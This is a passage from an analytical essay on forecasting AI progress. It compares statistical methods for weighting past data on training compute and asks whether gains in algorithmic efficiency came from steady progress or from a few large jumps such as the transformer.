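A forecaster who can't tell whether the training pauses of 2026 will recur doesn't have to choose between keeping that year and dropping it. Keeping a period gives it full weight and dropping it gives it none, but any weight in between is possible. In a least-squares fit, the forecaster chooses a and g to minimise

Σ ωᵢ · (log Cᵢ − a − g·tᵢ)²

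where ωᵢ is the weight of model i. Setting ω to 0 before 2018 and 1 afterwards is the same as starting the fit at a break. Setting it to 0.3 before 2018 lets the older models steady the estimate without dominating it.

The forecaster can also fit a growth rate to each period and average the rates, which is safer when the trend jumps between periods. Epoch AI's fits on either side of AlphaZero gave growth of 9.5x and 6.3x a year, while a single line through both periods gave 4.3x. Any weighted average of the two rates would fall between 6.3x and 9.5x.

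### The 2022 projection

*Projecting compute trends in Machine Learning* (2022), by Besiroglu, Heim and Sevilla of Epoch AI, averages a fast and a slow rate. The fast rate comes from models released since 2010, whose training compute doubled about every six months. The slow rate comes from earlier models, whose training compute doubled about every 20 months, close to Moore's law. Because the early data are sparse, the researchers took the geometric mean of the fitted slow rate and the rate implied by a 20-month doubling time.

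The growth rate for a future year t is

g(t) = g_fast^w(t) · g_slow^(1 − w(t))

The weight w(t) is 1 in 2022 and falls towards 0 after that. Models from before 2010 therefore barely affect the projection for 2025 but largely determine growth after 2050. Few other methods let the relevance of a period depend on how far ahead one is forecasting.

How fast the weight falls depends on the "reversion date", when growth is assumed to be about halfway back to Moore's law. Nobody knows that date, so each of the 10,000 simulated paths uses a random one. Each path also uses growth rates refitted to a random resample of the models.

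### Spending limits and reversion dates

The reversion dates come from an argument about money. Carey (2018), in *Interpreting AI compute trends*, pointed out that if training compute grows much faster than computing gets cheaper, the cost of the largest training run must grow too, and eventually nobody can pay for it. The time left is

T = log₁₀(S_max / S₀) / (g_C − g_P)

where S₀ is the cost of the largest run today, S_max is the most anyone would spend, g_C is the growth of compute and g_P is the rate at which computation gets cheaper, both in OOM a year.

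Carey put the cost of AlphaGo Zero at roughly $10 million. He set the upper limit at $200 billion, or 1% of US GDP, about the share the country spent on the Manhattan Project at its peak. Using OpenAI's estimate of compute growth, he found that costs would reach the limit in five to six years. His footnotes mistakenly use the number of years per tenfold increase as the number of tenfold increases per year. Correcting this gives 4.5 to 5.5 years, which doesn't undermine his argument. He thought companies would stop somewhat sooner, at about $20 billion, and that much better specialised chips could add three or four years.

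Epoch AI repeated this analysis with its own slower growth rate, a doubling every six months, and got three scenarios. The next table reproduces its figures by assuming, as Carey did, that spending had room to grow 20,000-fold.

| Scenario | Weight | Time for computing costs to fall tenfold | Years until the spending limit | Extra years from specialised chips | Fast growth lasts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
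| Bearish | 0.75 | 12 years | 8.3 | 0 | about 8 years |
| Middle | 0.20 | 7 years | 9.4 | about 3 | about 12 years |
| Bullish | 0.05 | 4 years | 12.2 | about 6 | about 18 years |

Lohn and Musser made a similar argument in a 2022 paper with the same title as OpenAI's post, *AI and Compute*. They extended OpenAI's 3.4-month doubling time and priced the compute at Google's cloud rates. On that trend, the largest training run would cost more than US GDP by June 2026. Falling compute prices would delay that date only slightly, to November 2026 if compute per dollar doubled every four years and to May 2027 if it doubled every two years.

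They also compared the trend with the supply of chips. By the end of 2025, a single model on the trend would have needed every AI chip in every data centre for three years. A tenfold error in their estimate of the supply would have moved that date by only a year. GPT-3 was already below the trend, which predicted 20,000 petaFLOPS-days of compute when GPT-3 used about 3,600 (a petaFLOPS-day is about 8.6×10¹⁹ FLOP).

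Fast years complicate a forecast. Garfinkel's *Reinterpreting “AI and Compute”* notes that if compute has grown faster than people thought, its growth is also less sustainable than they thought. Suppose spending can still grow 20,000-fold and computing costs fall tenfold every 12 years. Compute growing 5.3x a year would reach the spending limit in 6.7 years, and compute growing 3.3x a year would reach it in 9.9 years. The slower path would end with 1.8 times as much compute, because the developer would be buying cheaper chips by then. The growth rate therefore has a large effect on when compute reaches a given level but little effect on the level at which the fast trend ends.

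The 2022 simulation leaves out this link. It draws the growth rate and the reversion date separately, so a path with unusually fast growth is no more likely than other paths to slow down early.

Epoch AI's Direct Approach model of 2023 handles the problem better. Instead of setting a reversion date, it caps the cost of a training run at a share of world output, with an 80% range of 0.0137% to 1.46%. With world output at about $117 trillion, that is $16 billion to $1.7 trillion. The model converts uncapped spending v into

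l · (1 − e^(−v/l))

where l is the cap. Spending follows its old trend while v is small, reaches 63% of the cap when v equals l, and then levels off. Faster growth therefore leads to an earlier slowdown, without a separate assumption about the date.

### The projected medians and the weight formula

The next table compares Epoch AI's medians for the largest training run with what each rate would give on its own. The outer columns start from Epoch AI's 2025 median of 10²⁵·⁹⁰ FLOP, which turned out to be well below the largest known run that year.

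| Year | Slow rate only | Published median | Published range | Fast rate only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 10²⁶·⁸⁰ | 10²⁸·⁶⁷ | 10²⁶·⁷¹ to 10²⁹·⁴⁷ | 10²⁸·⁹¹ |
| 2050 | 10³⁰·⁴² | 10³⁵·²⁶ | 10³¹·⁷⁸ to 10³⁸·⁸⁶ | 10⁴⁰·⁹⁵ |

The median for 2030 is 1.7 times lower than it would be if the fast trend continued, so the weighting changes the central forecast little over the first eight years. By 2050 the median is almost six orders of magnitude lower than the continued trend, and the range around it spans a factor of about 12 million.

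The researchers called these projections rather than predictions. They thought Moore's law might break down over the next few decades, which could push growth below even the slow rate.

The weight formula, rearranged, is

w(t) = exp(−(t − 2022)² / (2·(R − 2022)²))

where R is the reversion date. The accompanying text gives the weight at that date as one half, but the formula gives exp(−1/2), or about 0.61. With doubling times of 6 and 20 months, growth at the reversion date is then about 0.375 OOM a year (2.4x) instead of 0.33 (2.1x). The weight reaches one half about 18% later than intended, 9.4 years after 2022 if the reversion date is 2030. Replacing the factor 1/2 in the exponent with ln 2 would fix it.

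Correcting this would lower the long-run projections somewhat, but there seems to be another discrepancy. The published medians rise by 0.25 OOM a year between 2070 and 2080. Growth should be close to 0.18 OOM a year by then, because the formula puts almost no weight on the fast rate in any of the three scenarios. The simulation presumably used a rule or an input that the written description leaves out, so anyone reusing the method should check the code first.

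Using a geometric mean also affects the forecast. With equal weights it gives 0.33 OOM a year, while an ordinary average of the two rates gives 0.39. Over ten years that is about a fourfold difference in compute.

### Discounting old data and averaging over windows

Statisticians have more general ways to weight the past, which don't require an opinion about each period. The simplest is exponentially discounted least squares, which minimises

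Σ γ^(T − t) · (log C_t − a − g·t)²

where T is the latest year and γ is a number between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.8, each year counts for 20% less than the one after it, so an observation loses half its weight in about three years.

Pesaran and Pick, in *Forecast Combination Across Estimation Windows* (2011), study a version that averages past growth rates:

ĝ = (1 − γ)/(1 − γ^T) · Σ γ^(T − t) · x_t

Here x_t is growth in year t and T is now the number of years. The weakness of this method is that it keeps discounting older years however long the record is, so the estimate is never more precise than an equal-weighted average of (1 + γ)/(1 − γ) years, which is nine years when γ is 0.8. The result also depends heavily on γ. In their calculations for 100 observations with one break, discounting with γ = 0.95 did better than averaging over windows when the break was large and worse when it was small.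 With γ = 0.99, the results were reversed.

Averaging over windows means making the same forecast from several start dates and taking the mean:

ŷ = (1/m) · Σ ŷ(wᵢ)

where m is the number of windows and ŷ(wᵢ) is the forecast from window wᵢ. Every window includes the latest years and only the longest ones include the earliest, so recent data automatically count for more.

The table compares these methods on the earlier example, in which growth was 7x a year for eight years and then 4x a year for the last three. Each year's growth varies around its average with a standard deviation of 0.3 OOM. The error in the last column combines bias and noise.

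| Method | Weight on the three years since the break | Average estimate | Typical error, OOM a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| All eleven years equally | 27% | 6.0x | 0.20 |
| Average of windows from 3 to 11 years | 51% | 5.3x | 0.16 |
| Discounting with γ = 0.8 | 53% | 5.2x | 0.16 |
| Discounting with γ = 0.5 | 88% | 4.3x | 0.18 |
| Last three years only | 100% | 4.0x | 0.17 |

The best single window covers four years and also has an error of 0.16, but a forecaster can find it only by knowing when the break happened and how large it was. Averaging over windows does as well without that knowledge. If growth had never changed, using all eleven years equally would have been best, with an error of 0.09, and averaging over windows would have been only slightly worse, at 0.11.

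The main weakness of averaging over windows is that it handles large breaks poorly, because the longest windows keep pulling the estimate towards the old rate long after it ended. Pesaran and Pick also ran simulations in which the forecaster had to estimate the date of the break. Averaging did better than starting at the estimated break when the change was up to 0.75 times the standard deviation of the noise, but worse when the change was equal to the standard deviation.

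The gains on real data can be small. In forecasts of weekly returns on futures for 20 stock indices, averaging over windows reduced the typical error by about 3% compared with starting at the latest estimated break, but using the whole record did nearly as well. Stock returns are so noisy that we can probably infer little from them about a series with as strong a trend as training compute.

Methods that select one window can also work well. In simulations, *Rolling Window Selection in FAR Models with Structural Instabilities* (2026) finds that choosing the window length cuts forecast error by at least 28%, compared with using the full sample, when a relationship breaks or shifts smoothly. It finds no gain when the relationship is stable.

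The drawback of selection is that a small change in the data can abruptly change the estimate. *Adaptive Window Selection for Financial Risk Forecasting* (2026) works through a case with 250 observations before a break and 250 after it. Its rule rejects the full window if a quarter of the squared difference between the two averages exceeds a threshold. The older observations therefore go from supplying half the estimate to supplying none of it as soon as the threshold is crossed. A forecast of AI compute that selected years this way could change sharply because of one new model.

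### Averaging over break dates

Bayesian averaging gives each possible break a weight according to how well it explains the data. For a growth rate g and break dates τ,

p(g | data) = Σ p(τ | data) · p(g | τ, data)

The forecast then includes uncertainty about both the date of the break and the growth after it. The same rule works for averaging over different types of curve.

A common shortcut gives each candidate a weight proportional to exp(−BIC/2), assuming all were equally plausible before seeing the data. For Epoch AI's 2024 fits to frontier models, this gives the line with a kink 70% of the weight, the line with a jump 30%, and the straight line about 0.002%. The combined growth rate is 4.4x a year, between the two broken lines' rates of 4.2x and 4.8x.

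Giving the straight line a weight of 0.002% is almost the same as dropping it. That weight is hard to take literally, because cross-validation found much less difference between the curves. It depends on errors in the data being independent, which they probably aren't for models that share chips and budgets. The weights also cover only the curves the analyst thought to include.

A forecaster should also allow for breaks that haven't happened yet. *Forecasting Time Series Subject to Multiple Structural Breaks* (Pesaran, Pettenuzzo and Timmermann, 2004) treats the lengths of past regimes and the sizes of past changes as samples from wider distributions, and draws possible future breaks from the same distributions. Older regimes are then useful even if their growth rates are obsolete, because they show how often growth changes and by how much. In the paper's test on US Treasury bill interest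 rates, this method gave better forecasts than methods that ignore breaks, particularly at long horizons.

The record of AI compute has too few breaks for this to work as well. If the frontier had one break in the 14 years after 2010, a rough estimate of the chance of a break is 7% a year, or about 31% over five years. Counting another break in 2020 would double the yearly estimate and raise the five-year estimate to 54%. With so few examples, the answer would depend largely on initial assumptions about how often breaks occur.

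### Growth rates that drift

Growth may also change a little all the time, in which case looking for breaks is a mistake. To see what this does to a forecast, it helps to start with a model in which the growth rate is fixed. Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, describe technology costs as a random walk with drift:

y_t = y_(t−1) + μ + n_t

Here y is the logarithm of cost, μ is its average yearly change and n is random noise with standard deviation K. In an ordinary trend line, a surprise in one year says nothing about the next. In a random walk it shifts the level for good, and the forecast starts from the latest value instead of the fitted line. With K known, the expected squared error of a forecast τ years ahead is

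K² · (τ + τ²/m)

where m is the number of past yearly changes in the estimate. The first term comes from future surprises and the second from the error in the estimated rate. If K is 0.3 OOM, a five-year forecast from ten yearly changes has a standard error of 0.82 OOM, or a factor of 6.6. An endless record would reduce this only to a factor of 4.7, so under this model there is a limit to what a better choice of past years can achieve.

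Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies, including transistors, solar panels and many chemicals. They made thousands of forecasts from past dates, each using only the five yearly changes before that date. The errors grew with the horizon roughly as their theory predicted, once they accounted for the tendency of good and bad years to cluster. They did not model breaks explicitly, but the data contained some, and they concluded that breaks were not large or common enough to prevent useful forecasts. They excluded 13 technologies without a significant improvement in cost, which may make progress look steadier than it is.

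To let growth itself drift, replace the fixed μ with

μ_t = μ_(t−1) + u_t

where u has standard deviation q. Even if the forecaster knows today's growth rate exactly, the variance of a forecast τ years ahead becomes

K²·τ + q²·τ(τ + 1)(2τ + 1)/6

The second term grows roughly with the cube of the horizon. With K at 0.3 and q at 0.05, the standard error of a five-year forecast is a factor of 5.8, compared with 4.7 without drift. For a ten-year forecast, it is a factor of 23, compared with 8.9.

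If yearly growth is a drifting rate plus independent noise, exponential discounting is close to the best way to estimate the current rate. The right γ then follows from

q²/σ² = (1 − γ)²/γ

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise in yearly growth. With σ at 0.3, a γ of 0.8 corresponds to a typical drift of 0.07 OOM a year, enough to turn growth of 4x into 4.7x or 3.4x. This makes the choice of γ less arbitrary, because the forecaster can ask whether growth in AI compute really changes that much from one year to the next.

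However, q is hard to estimate from a short record because a few noisy years look much like a change in growth. A basic drifting model also treats a rise and a fall in growth as equally likely, even when companies are close to a spending limit.

### Averaging rates or averaging levels

Once a forecaster has chosen the weights, it still matters what they apply to. Take the three growth rates from Epoch AI's 2024 report, with illustrative weights of 0.5 on 4.2x a year, 0.3 on 5.3x and 0.2 on 3.3x. Averaging the logarithms gives

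0.5·log 4.2 + 0.3·log 5.3 + 0.2·log 3.3 = 0.633

or 4.3x a year, which compounds to about 1,460-fold growth over five years. Projecting each rate separately and averaging the resulting levels gives about 1,990-fold.

The second figure is higher because compounding increases the fastest path's share of the average. The path that grows 5.3x a year has 30% of the weight but accounts for 63% of the average level. Over ten years, the two methods differ by a factor of almost three.

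The two answers are both valid but suit different purposes. If the weights are probabilities that one of the three rates will hold throughout, 1,990-fold is the expected amount of compute, which matters for planning total electricity demand across many possible futures. The median is about 1,310-fold, from the 4.2x path. The log average is a reasonable single figure for a typical path. A forecaster who reports only "a weighted average" doesn't specify which kind, and that choice changes the five-year result by more than a third.

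### The judgement inside the weights

The main objection to weighting is that a forecaster can use it to make the same choice less visibly. In the illustrative weights above, the 4.2x and 3.3x estimates cover the same years and differ only in how they treat the AlphaGo pair. The weight of 0.2 on the lower rate therefore reflects a judgment about two models from 2017 rather than about which years to use. An analyst who accepts Epoch AI's much lower recent compute figures for those models might set that weight to zero. Keeping the other two weights in proportion would then raise the log average to 4.6x a year.

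The weights of 0.75, 0.20 and 0.05 in the 2022 projection are also the researchers' best guesses. Epoch AI acknowledged this when it published the code so that readers could try other weights. With the printed formula and the two doubling times, moving all the weight from the eight-year scenario to the eighteen-year one would raise projected compute about 3.5-fold in 2030 and more than 5,000-fold in 2050.

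Replacing the reversion date with a spending cap didn't remove such choices. In October 2023, Epoch AI raised the yearly growth of spending in its Direct Approach model from 34–91% to 146–246%, because it had decided to follow the trend for all significant training runs instead of only the very largest. Starting from $61 million, and before any cap, spending reaches about $700 million after five years at the middle of the old range and about $14 billion at the middle of the new one, which is 20 times as much.

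Weighting periods by judgement still has an advantage over dropping one, provided the forecaster publishes the weights and shows how changing them affects the results. A reader who disagrees can then give the disputed years somewhat more or less weight, which is difficult when the forecast leaves them out. Kumar and Manning, for example, reported how many models would cross a threshold under several weights on the historical growth rate.

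Forecasters could also set the weights by past accuracy, but estimating the weights adds error, and a plain average often does as well. *On the Forecast Combination Puzzle* (2015) examines why. In its simulation with structural breaks, two methods that reward recent accuracy were more robust than the plain average. A third, which estimates the weights by regression, performed poorly when it had only a short window of data. The record since 2010 contains only three separate five-year periods on which to test five-year forecasts of AI compute, so weights based on the accuracy of those forecasts would be very uncertain.

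## Algorithmic efficiency: steady progress or a few large jumps

The methods described so far start from a series of values, one for each model or year, but analysts have to infer algorithmic efficiency by comparing models. The estimate depends on the level of performance, the scale of training and the older method they choose for the comparison. Analysts also often assume a smooth curve before fitting anything, which makes it hard to tell whether some years were unusual.

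### How analysts infer efficiency

The simplest way to measure growth in algorithmic efficiency is to fix a level of performance and compare the compute that different models used to reach it. If one model used C₀ and another, t years later, used C₁, efficiency grew by a factor of (C₀/C₁)^(1/t) a year.

In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown retrained well-known image classifiers and counted the operations each needed to match AlexNet's accuracy. By 2019 the best one needed 44 times less compute than AlexNet had in 2012. The gain would have been 30-fold if AlexNet's developers had stopped after 62 of its 90 passes through the data, when it had almost reached its final accuracy. Over seven years, that difference lowers the rate of improvement only from about 1.7x to 1.6x a year.

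The chosen level of performance can matter much more. *Algorithmic progress in computer vision* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2022) estimated that the compute needed to classify 60% of test images correctly halved every 7.7 months. For 84% accuracy the halving time was 5.4 months, and for 88% it was 0.67 months, or about 20 days. An older method may need an enormous amount of compute to reach a very high accuracy, or may never reach it, so the first methods that reach it appear to bring a huge gain.

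To avoid relying on one level, Erdil and Besiroglu fitted accuracy to compute, dataset size and publication year together. In their equation, a year of progress is worth as much as multiplying compute by

exp(α_year / α_compute)

where α_year is the effect of one more year and α_compute is the effect of one more unit of log compute. Their central values of 0.159 and 0.154 give 2.8x a year, and the average over bootstrap resamples is slightly lower, at 2.5x.

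Ho and colleagues applied the same idea to language models, using the scaling law given at the start. The table compares the three estimates, with 95% intervals in brackets.

| Study | Sample | Period | Time for compute to halve | Gain a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hernandez and Brown | Retrained image classifiers | 2012 to 2019 | 16 months (no interval) | 1.7x |
| Erdil and Besiroglu | Published image classifiers | from 2012 | 9 months (4 to 25) | 2.5x (1.4x to 8x) |
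| Ho and colleagues | 231 language models, with at most three per paper in the main fit | 2012 to 2023 | 8.4 months (5 to 14) | 2.7x (1.8x to 5.3x) |

Ho and colleagues also tried the simpler approach on their data. The compute needed to match an older language model halved every 14.9 months for Megatron-LM, 5.9 months for GPT-2 and 6.9 months for Gopher. These are gains of 1.7x, 4.1x and 3.3x a year, so the choice of reference model changed the estimate about as much as the choice of years has changed estimates for training compute.

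### Whether the smooth trend is a finding or an assumption

Forecasters have extrapolated these rates as if progress were steady. Epoch AI's *Direct Approach Interactive Model* starts from the computer vision estimate of 0.4 OOM a year, with an 80% interval of 0.244 to 0.775, and adjusts it for differences between vision and other fields. Without that adjustment, ten years at the central rate would give a 10,000-fold gain.

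The studies behind such forecasts provide little evidence that progress was steady. Erdil and Besiroglu assumed a constant rate because they had too few models in the early years to estimate a separate rate for each year, and they warn readers not to conclude that the pace was constant. Ho and colleagues' preferred equation also has a constant rate, although versions in which the effect of scale changes over time fitted almost as well.

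Progress looks fairly gradual in Hernandez and Brown's results for individual models. GoogLeNet, a 2014 classifier, cut the compute needed to match AlexNet by a factor of 4.3. MobileNet then cut it by a further factor of 2.6, two versions of ShuffleNet by factors of 1.9 and 1.2, and EfficientNet by a factor of 1.8. The largest step, GoogLeNet's, supplied about 39% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale.

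Their figures for machine translation are much less even. The transformer, introduced in 2017, needed 61 times less compute to match a system from three years earlier. At the rate for image classification, the gain over three years would have been less than fivefold.

If progress consists of many small improvements, the average over a long window is a fair guide to the next few years, since no single improvement affects it much. In language modelling, two changes may have been large enough to affect the average substantially: the transformer, and the shift in 2022 when developers began sizing their models to use more data per parameter. A forecaster who uses the average rate since 2012 assumes that changes this large will keep occurring about as often as they did over that period.

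Ho and colleagues estimated the transformer's contribution by adding a term to their equation that lowers every transformer's prediction error by the same proportion. Using data on 103 transformers and 127 other models, they found that switching to the transformer improved performance as much as using 7.2 times the compute, with a 95% interval of 3.3 to 45.7. That is about 20% of the total gain on a logarithmic scale, or nearly two years of average progress. They separately calculated that the 2022 sizing rule reduced the compute needed by a factor of 1.75 for models the size of GPT-2 and by a factor of four for models the size of PaLM, Google's large model of 2022.

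They also tested whether the overall rate changed by letting it differ before and after a cutoff year, trying each year from 2016 to 2020. Progress was clearly faster after the start of 2017 than before, but for the other cutoffs it was usually only slightly faster afterwards. This counts against progress having stalled once the transformer arrived, though Ho and colleagues note that the test could easily miss a moderate change. When they excluded transformers, the central estimate of the halving time was 8.8 months, with an interval wide enough to include no progress.

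### What the controlled experiments found

Historical data make it hard to separate the effects of better algorithms from those of larger training runs, because algorithms improved as training runs grew. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues instead trained small models and changed one thing at a time. They wanted to see how much of the 22,000-fold gain estimated by Ho and colleagues they could trace to known innovations.

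They began with ablations, in which a researcher removes or replaces one component and measures how much more compute the model needs to reach the same error. They tested the activation function, the way the model encodes word order, normalisation, the learning-rate schedule and the optimiser. Most changes reduced the compute needed by less than a factor of two. Together, the changes from an older design to a modern transformer reduced it by a factor of 7.9, whereas multiplying the individual gains predicts a factor of 21.7. A forecaster who multiplies published gains from separate innovations will therefore tend to overestimate progress.

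Estimates from other work for better data, better tokenisers (which split text into tokens) and mixture-of-experts designs (which use only part of the network for each token) brought the total to about 76-fold, leaving a gap of about 290-fold.

The researchers then looked for gains that grow with scale. They trained three kinds of model at a range of sizes, from about 1.6 million to 29 million parameters. One was a modern transformer and another was a "retro" transformer without four later improvements. The third was an LSTM, the leading type of language model before the transformer. For each they fitted

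L − 1.9 = A · C^(−α)

where L is the prediction error, C is training compute and 1.9 is the error that no amount of training removes. The exponent α was 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.089 for the retro one, so the later improvements hardly changed how error falls with scale. For the LSTM it was only 0.067.

Setting two of these curves equal shows how the transformer's advantage grows. If α_T is the transformer's exponent and α_L the LSTM's, the advantage is proportional to

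C^(α_T/α_L − 1)

where C is the transformer's compute. With the measured exponents, the advantage slightly more than doubles for every tenfold increase in compute. It was about eightfold at a high error that small models could reach, and 29-fold at a lower one. Extrapolated to the compute levels of 2017, it was about 77-fold.

Gundlach and colleagues estimate that, at 2023 compute levels, the move from LSTMs to early transformers increased efficiency 352-fold and the new sizing rule increased it 3.7-fold. Everything else they counted increased it about 2.6-fold. Multiplied together, these gains come to about 3,360-fold, which is 81% of the gain Ho and colleagues estimated, measured on a logarithmic scale. On the same scale, the transformer accounts for 72% of the 3,360-fold gain and the sizing rule for 16%.

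This supports jumps much more strongly than the 20% that Ho and colleagues attributed to the transformer. The two results conflict less than they seem to, because Ho and colleagues' equation gives transformers the same proportional reduction in error at every scale. The transformer's estimated gain is 6.6-fold at 10²² FLOP and 7.2-fold at 10²⁵, so Ho and colleagues could not have detected an advantage that grows quickly with compute, and would have counted most of that growth as general progress over time.

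A large weakness of the experiments is that the biggest training runs used around 10¹⁷ FLOP, so the 2023 figures extrapolate about five orders of magnitude beyond them. Changing the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, while holding the error measured at 10¹⁶ FLOP fixed, gives a total gain of between 485-fold and 35,860-fold. Developers also had years to learn how to scale transformers, and the researchers accept that similar effort might have made LSTMs scale better. The finding that a few innovations dominate held up better in these checks than the size of the total gain.

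### What happens when a forecaster removes the jumps

The next table shows both estimates spread evenly over their periods, with and without the two large changes. For Ho and colleagues, the gains removed are 7.2-fold for the transformer and fourfold, the upper estimate, for the sizing rule.

| Gains included | Ho and colleagues, 2014 to 2023 | Gundlach and colleagues, 2012 to 2023 |
|---|---|---|
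| All gains | 22,000-fold, or 3.0x/year | 3,360-fold, or 2.1x/year |
| Without the transformer | 3,100-fold, or 2.4x/year | 9.5-fold, or 1.2x/year |
| Without the transformer or the sizing rule | 760-fold, or 2.1x/year | 2.6-fold, or 1.1x/year |

Ho and colleagues counted the 22,000-fold gain from 2014, which gives a shorter period than the eleven years Gundlach and colleagues used. Gundlach and colleagues compare their own 2.1x a year with 2.83x for Ho and colleagues, but a 22,000-fold gain over eleven years is only 2.5x a year. Part of the apparent disagreement therefore comes from dividing the gain over different numbers of years.

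Excluding both changes lowers a ten-year forecast of efficiency gains from 67,000-fold to 1,600-fold with Ho and colleagues' numbers, and from 1,600-fold to 2.4-fold with Gundlach and colleagues' numbers. A 2.4-fold gain would mean that algorithms hardly improve for a decade.

Removing the transformer differs from removing AlphaGo Zero from a fit to training compute, because nearly every later language model benefited from the transformer, while AlphaGo Zero's budget did not carry over to later models. A ten-year projection that leaves the transformer out of the growth rate assumes that nobody will find anything comparable in that time. The record does not support this assumption, since the transformer arrived only five years into the period. The assumption is much safer for a one-year forecast, because a large jump is unlikely in any particular year.

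Starting the window after 2017 doesn't remove the transformer's effect either, because its advantage over the LSTM kept growing as developers trained larger models. Gundlach and colleagues calculate that a series of modern transformers, trained with compute growing 4.1x a year, would appear to gain about 63% a year in efficiency relative to LSTMs even if nobody changed the algorithm. The same series would show no efficiency growth relative to an ordinary transformer.

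This may be why Ho and colleagues found no slowdown after the transformer. It also means that efficiency forecasts depend on compute forecasts. If compute growth fell from 4.1x to 2.5x a year, the apparent yearly gain relative to LSTMs would fall from 63% to about 37%. A forecaster who assumed slower compute growth but kept the historical efficiency rate would overestimate effective compute.

### Modelling jumps as rare events

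A forecaster can keep the jumps in the record without treating them as steady progress. One way is to combine a slow background trend with occasional jumps:

log E(t + τ) = log E(t) + g·τ + J₁ + … + J_N

Here E is efficiency, g is the background growth rate and J₁ to J_N are the sizes of the N jumps in the next τ years. If jumps arrive independently at an average rate of λ a year, N follows a Poisson distribution and the chance of no jump is exp(−λτ).

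The expected growth of log E is (g + λ·J̄)·τ, where J̄ is the average size of a jump. If the forecaster estimates g, λ and J̄ from the same record, this equals the ordinary average growth rate multiplied by τ. The jump model therefore changes the range of the forecast but not its average.

Suppose a jump the size of the transformer arrives once a decade on average. The background rates come from the second row of the previous table, which spreads the sizing rule evenly over the years.

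| Jumps in ten years | Probability | Gain with Ho and colleagues' numbers | Gain with Gundlach and colleagues' numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 37% | 7,500-fold | 8-fold |
| One | 37% | 54,000-fold | 2,700-fold |
| Two | 18% | 390,000-fold | 960,000-fold |
| Three or more | 8% | higher | higher |

With Ho and colleagues' numbers, a decade without a jump still brings most of the expected progress on a logarithmic scale, so a smooth trend is a reasonable approximation. With Gundlach and colleagues' numbers, the smooth trend forecasts a 1,600-fold improvement, but there is a 37% chance that efficiency improves only about eightfold. The figures for two jumps are probably too high because they assume that every jump is worth 352-fold, the value the transformer had reached after six years of growing compute. A jump late in the decade would have less time to grow.

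The frequency of jumps is the hardest part to estimate. One jump in eleven years is compatible, at the 95% level, with rates from one every two years to about one every 400 years. The count also depends on how large a change must be to qualify as a jump. Gundlach and colleagues cite an estimate by Ho and Berg (2025) that the move to reasoning models was equivalent to a tenfold increase in training compute, although these models cost more to run. If that change, the transformer and the sizing rule all count, there has been about one jump every four years. The chance of a decade without one then falls from 37% to 8%, but the average jump is smaller.

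Reasoning models are some evidence that large changes recur, since they arrived after the period both studies cover. An analyst in 2023 who had dismissed the transformer as a one-off would not have anticipated them.

Jumps may also become less frequent if compute grows more slowly. Epoch AI's *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities* describes a review by a University of Chicago team, which found that the largest historical advances needed a lot of compute to develop and test. Gundlach and colleagues argue that an innovation whose benefit grows with scale can look minor or even harmful in a small experiment, so researchers without large clusters may discard it. A forecaster who accepts this should make λ depend on the compute available for experiments instead of keeping it fixed.

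### Why the estimates from 2025 are higher

Recent estimates of efficiency growth are mostly above the historical 2x to 3x a year. They cover later years, but they also measure performance differently.

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, calculated capability scores for 179 models from 38 tests, using the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They then assumed that

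score = k · ln(compute) + b

where k is the benefit of more compute and b is the quality of the algorithms. If b rises by Δb in a year, the compute needed for a given score falls by a factor of exp(Δb/k). With Δb at 0.297 and k at 0.168, the result is about 6x a year.

The uncertainty is mainly in k. The researchers estimated it from three families of Meta's Llama models, each with four models trained in the same way but at different sizes. The first family gives a gain of 5x a year, the second 4x and the third 20x. With the statistical error for each included, the estimates range from 1x, or no progress, to 50x. The researchers distrust the result for the third family but had no strong reason to exclude it. A dispute about one group of models therefore affects this estimate too, even though those models are used only to measure the effect of compute.

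The estimate also depends on the period used. A search for a break in these scores again dates the acceleration to April 2024, when growth at the frontier rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year. If compute contributed about 0.25 units a year throughout, as the average figures imply, algorithms' contribution rose from 0.10 to 0.44. With the same k, the efficiency gain would have risen from about 1.8x to 14x a year, so 6x would describe neither period well.

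This calculation is only illustrative. The search method found an acceleration in 38% of simulated cases where none had happened, and the equation assumes that better algorithms help equally at every scale, which Gundlach and colleagues' experiments contradict.

*Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), gives the highest figures. It measures "catch-up" progress, meaning how quickly the compute needed to match an existing model falls after that model appears. Using data from 2023 to 2025, it takes several scores on a capability index, finds the models that reached each score with less compute than any earlier model, and fits a line to their compute over time. The median of the resulting rates is 16x a year and a weighted average is 57x, rounded up to 60x in the title.

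Much of the difference between those two figures comes from one score threshold. For models scoring at least 45, the fitted rate is about 30,000x a year, based on six models released within seven months of 2025. Fitting training compute to a very short window has the same problem. Leaving out that threshold lowers the weighted average to about 25x and barely changes the median. Starting the data in July 2024 gives a median of 17x and a weighted average of 71x, so the later start makes less difference than the choice between median and weighted average.

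A critic commenting on the LessWrong version of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* argued that such widely spread results showed that the method was unreliable. The critic also pointed out that newer models may be better tuned to the tests, and that reasoning models replace some training compute with compute used when the model runs. The author agreed that the exact figure was uncertain and gave a personal forecast of 20x for the following year, with an 80% interval of 2x to 200x. They disagreed more about the method than about the likely speed of progress, since the critic still expected a roughly 13-fold fall in the compute needed to match one recent DeepSeek model.

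Catch-up can be faster than progress at the frontier because a developer can train a small model on the outputs of a larger one. The MIRI estimate also includes improvements made after the main training run, while Ho and colleagues' 2024 study does not. Ho, Denain and colleagues reduced the effect of training on larger models' outputs by dropping models they knew had been trained this way.

Better data may explain part of the remaining gain. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* suggests that most of what analysts call algorithmic progress might come from better data, and warns that relaxing some statistical assumptions could change estimates by close to a factor of ten. Gundlach and colleagues put the gain from data up to 2023 at no more than about threefold, but did not test this themselves. If data quality has since become the main source of gains, the history of new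 architectures is a weaker guide to how often large gains will come.

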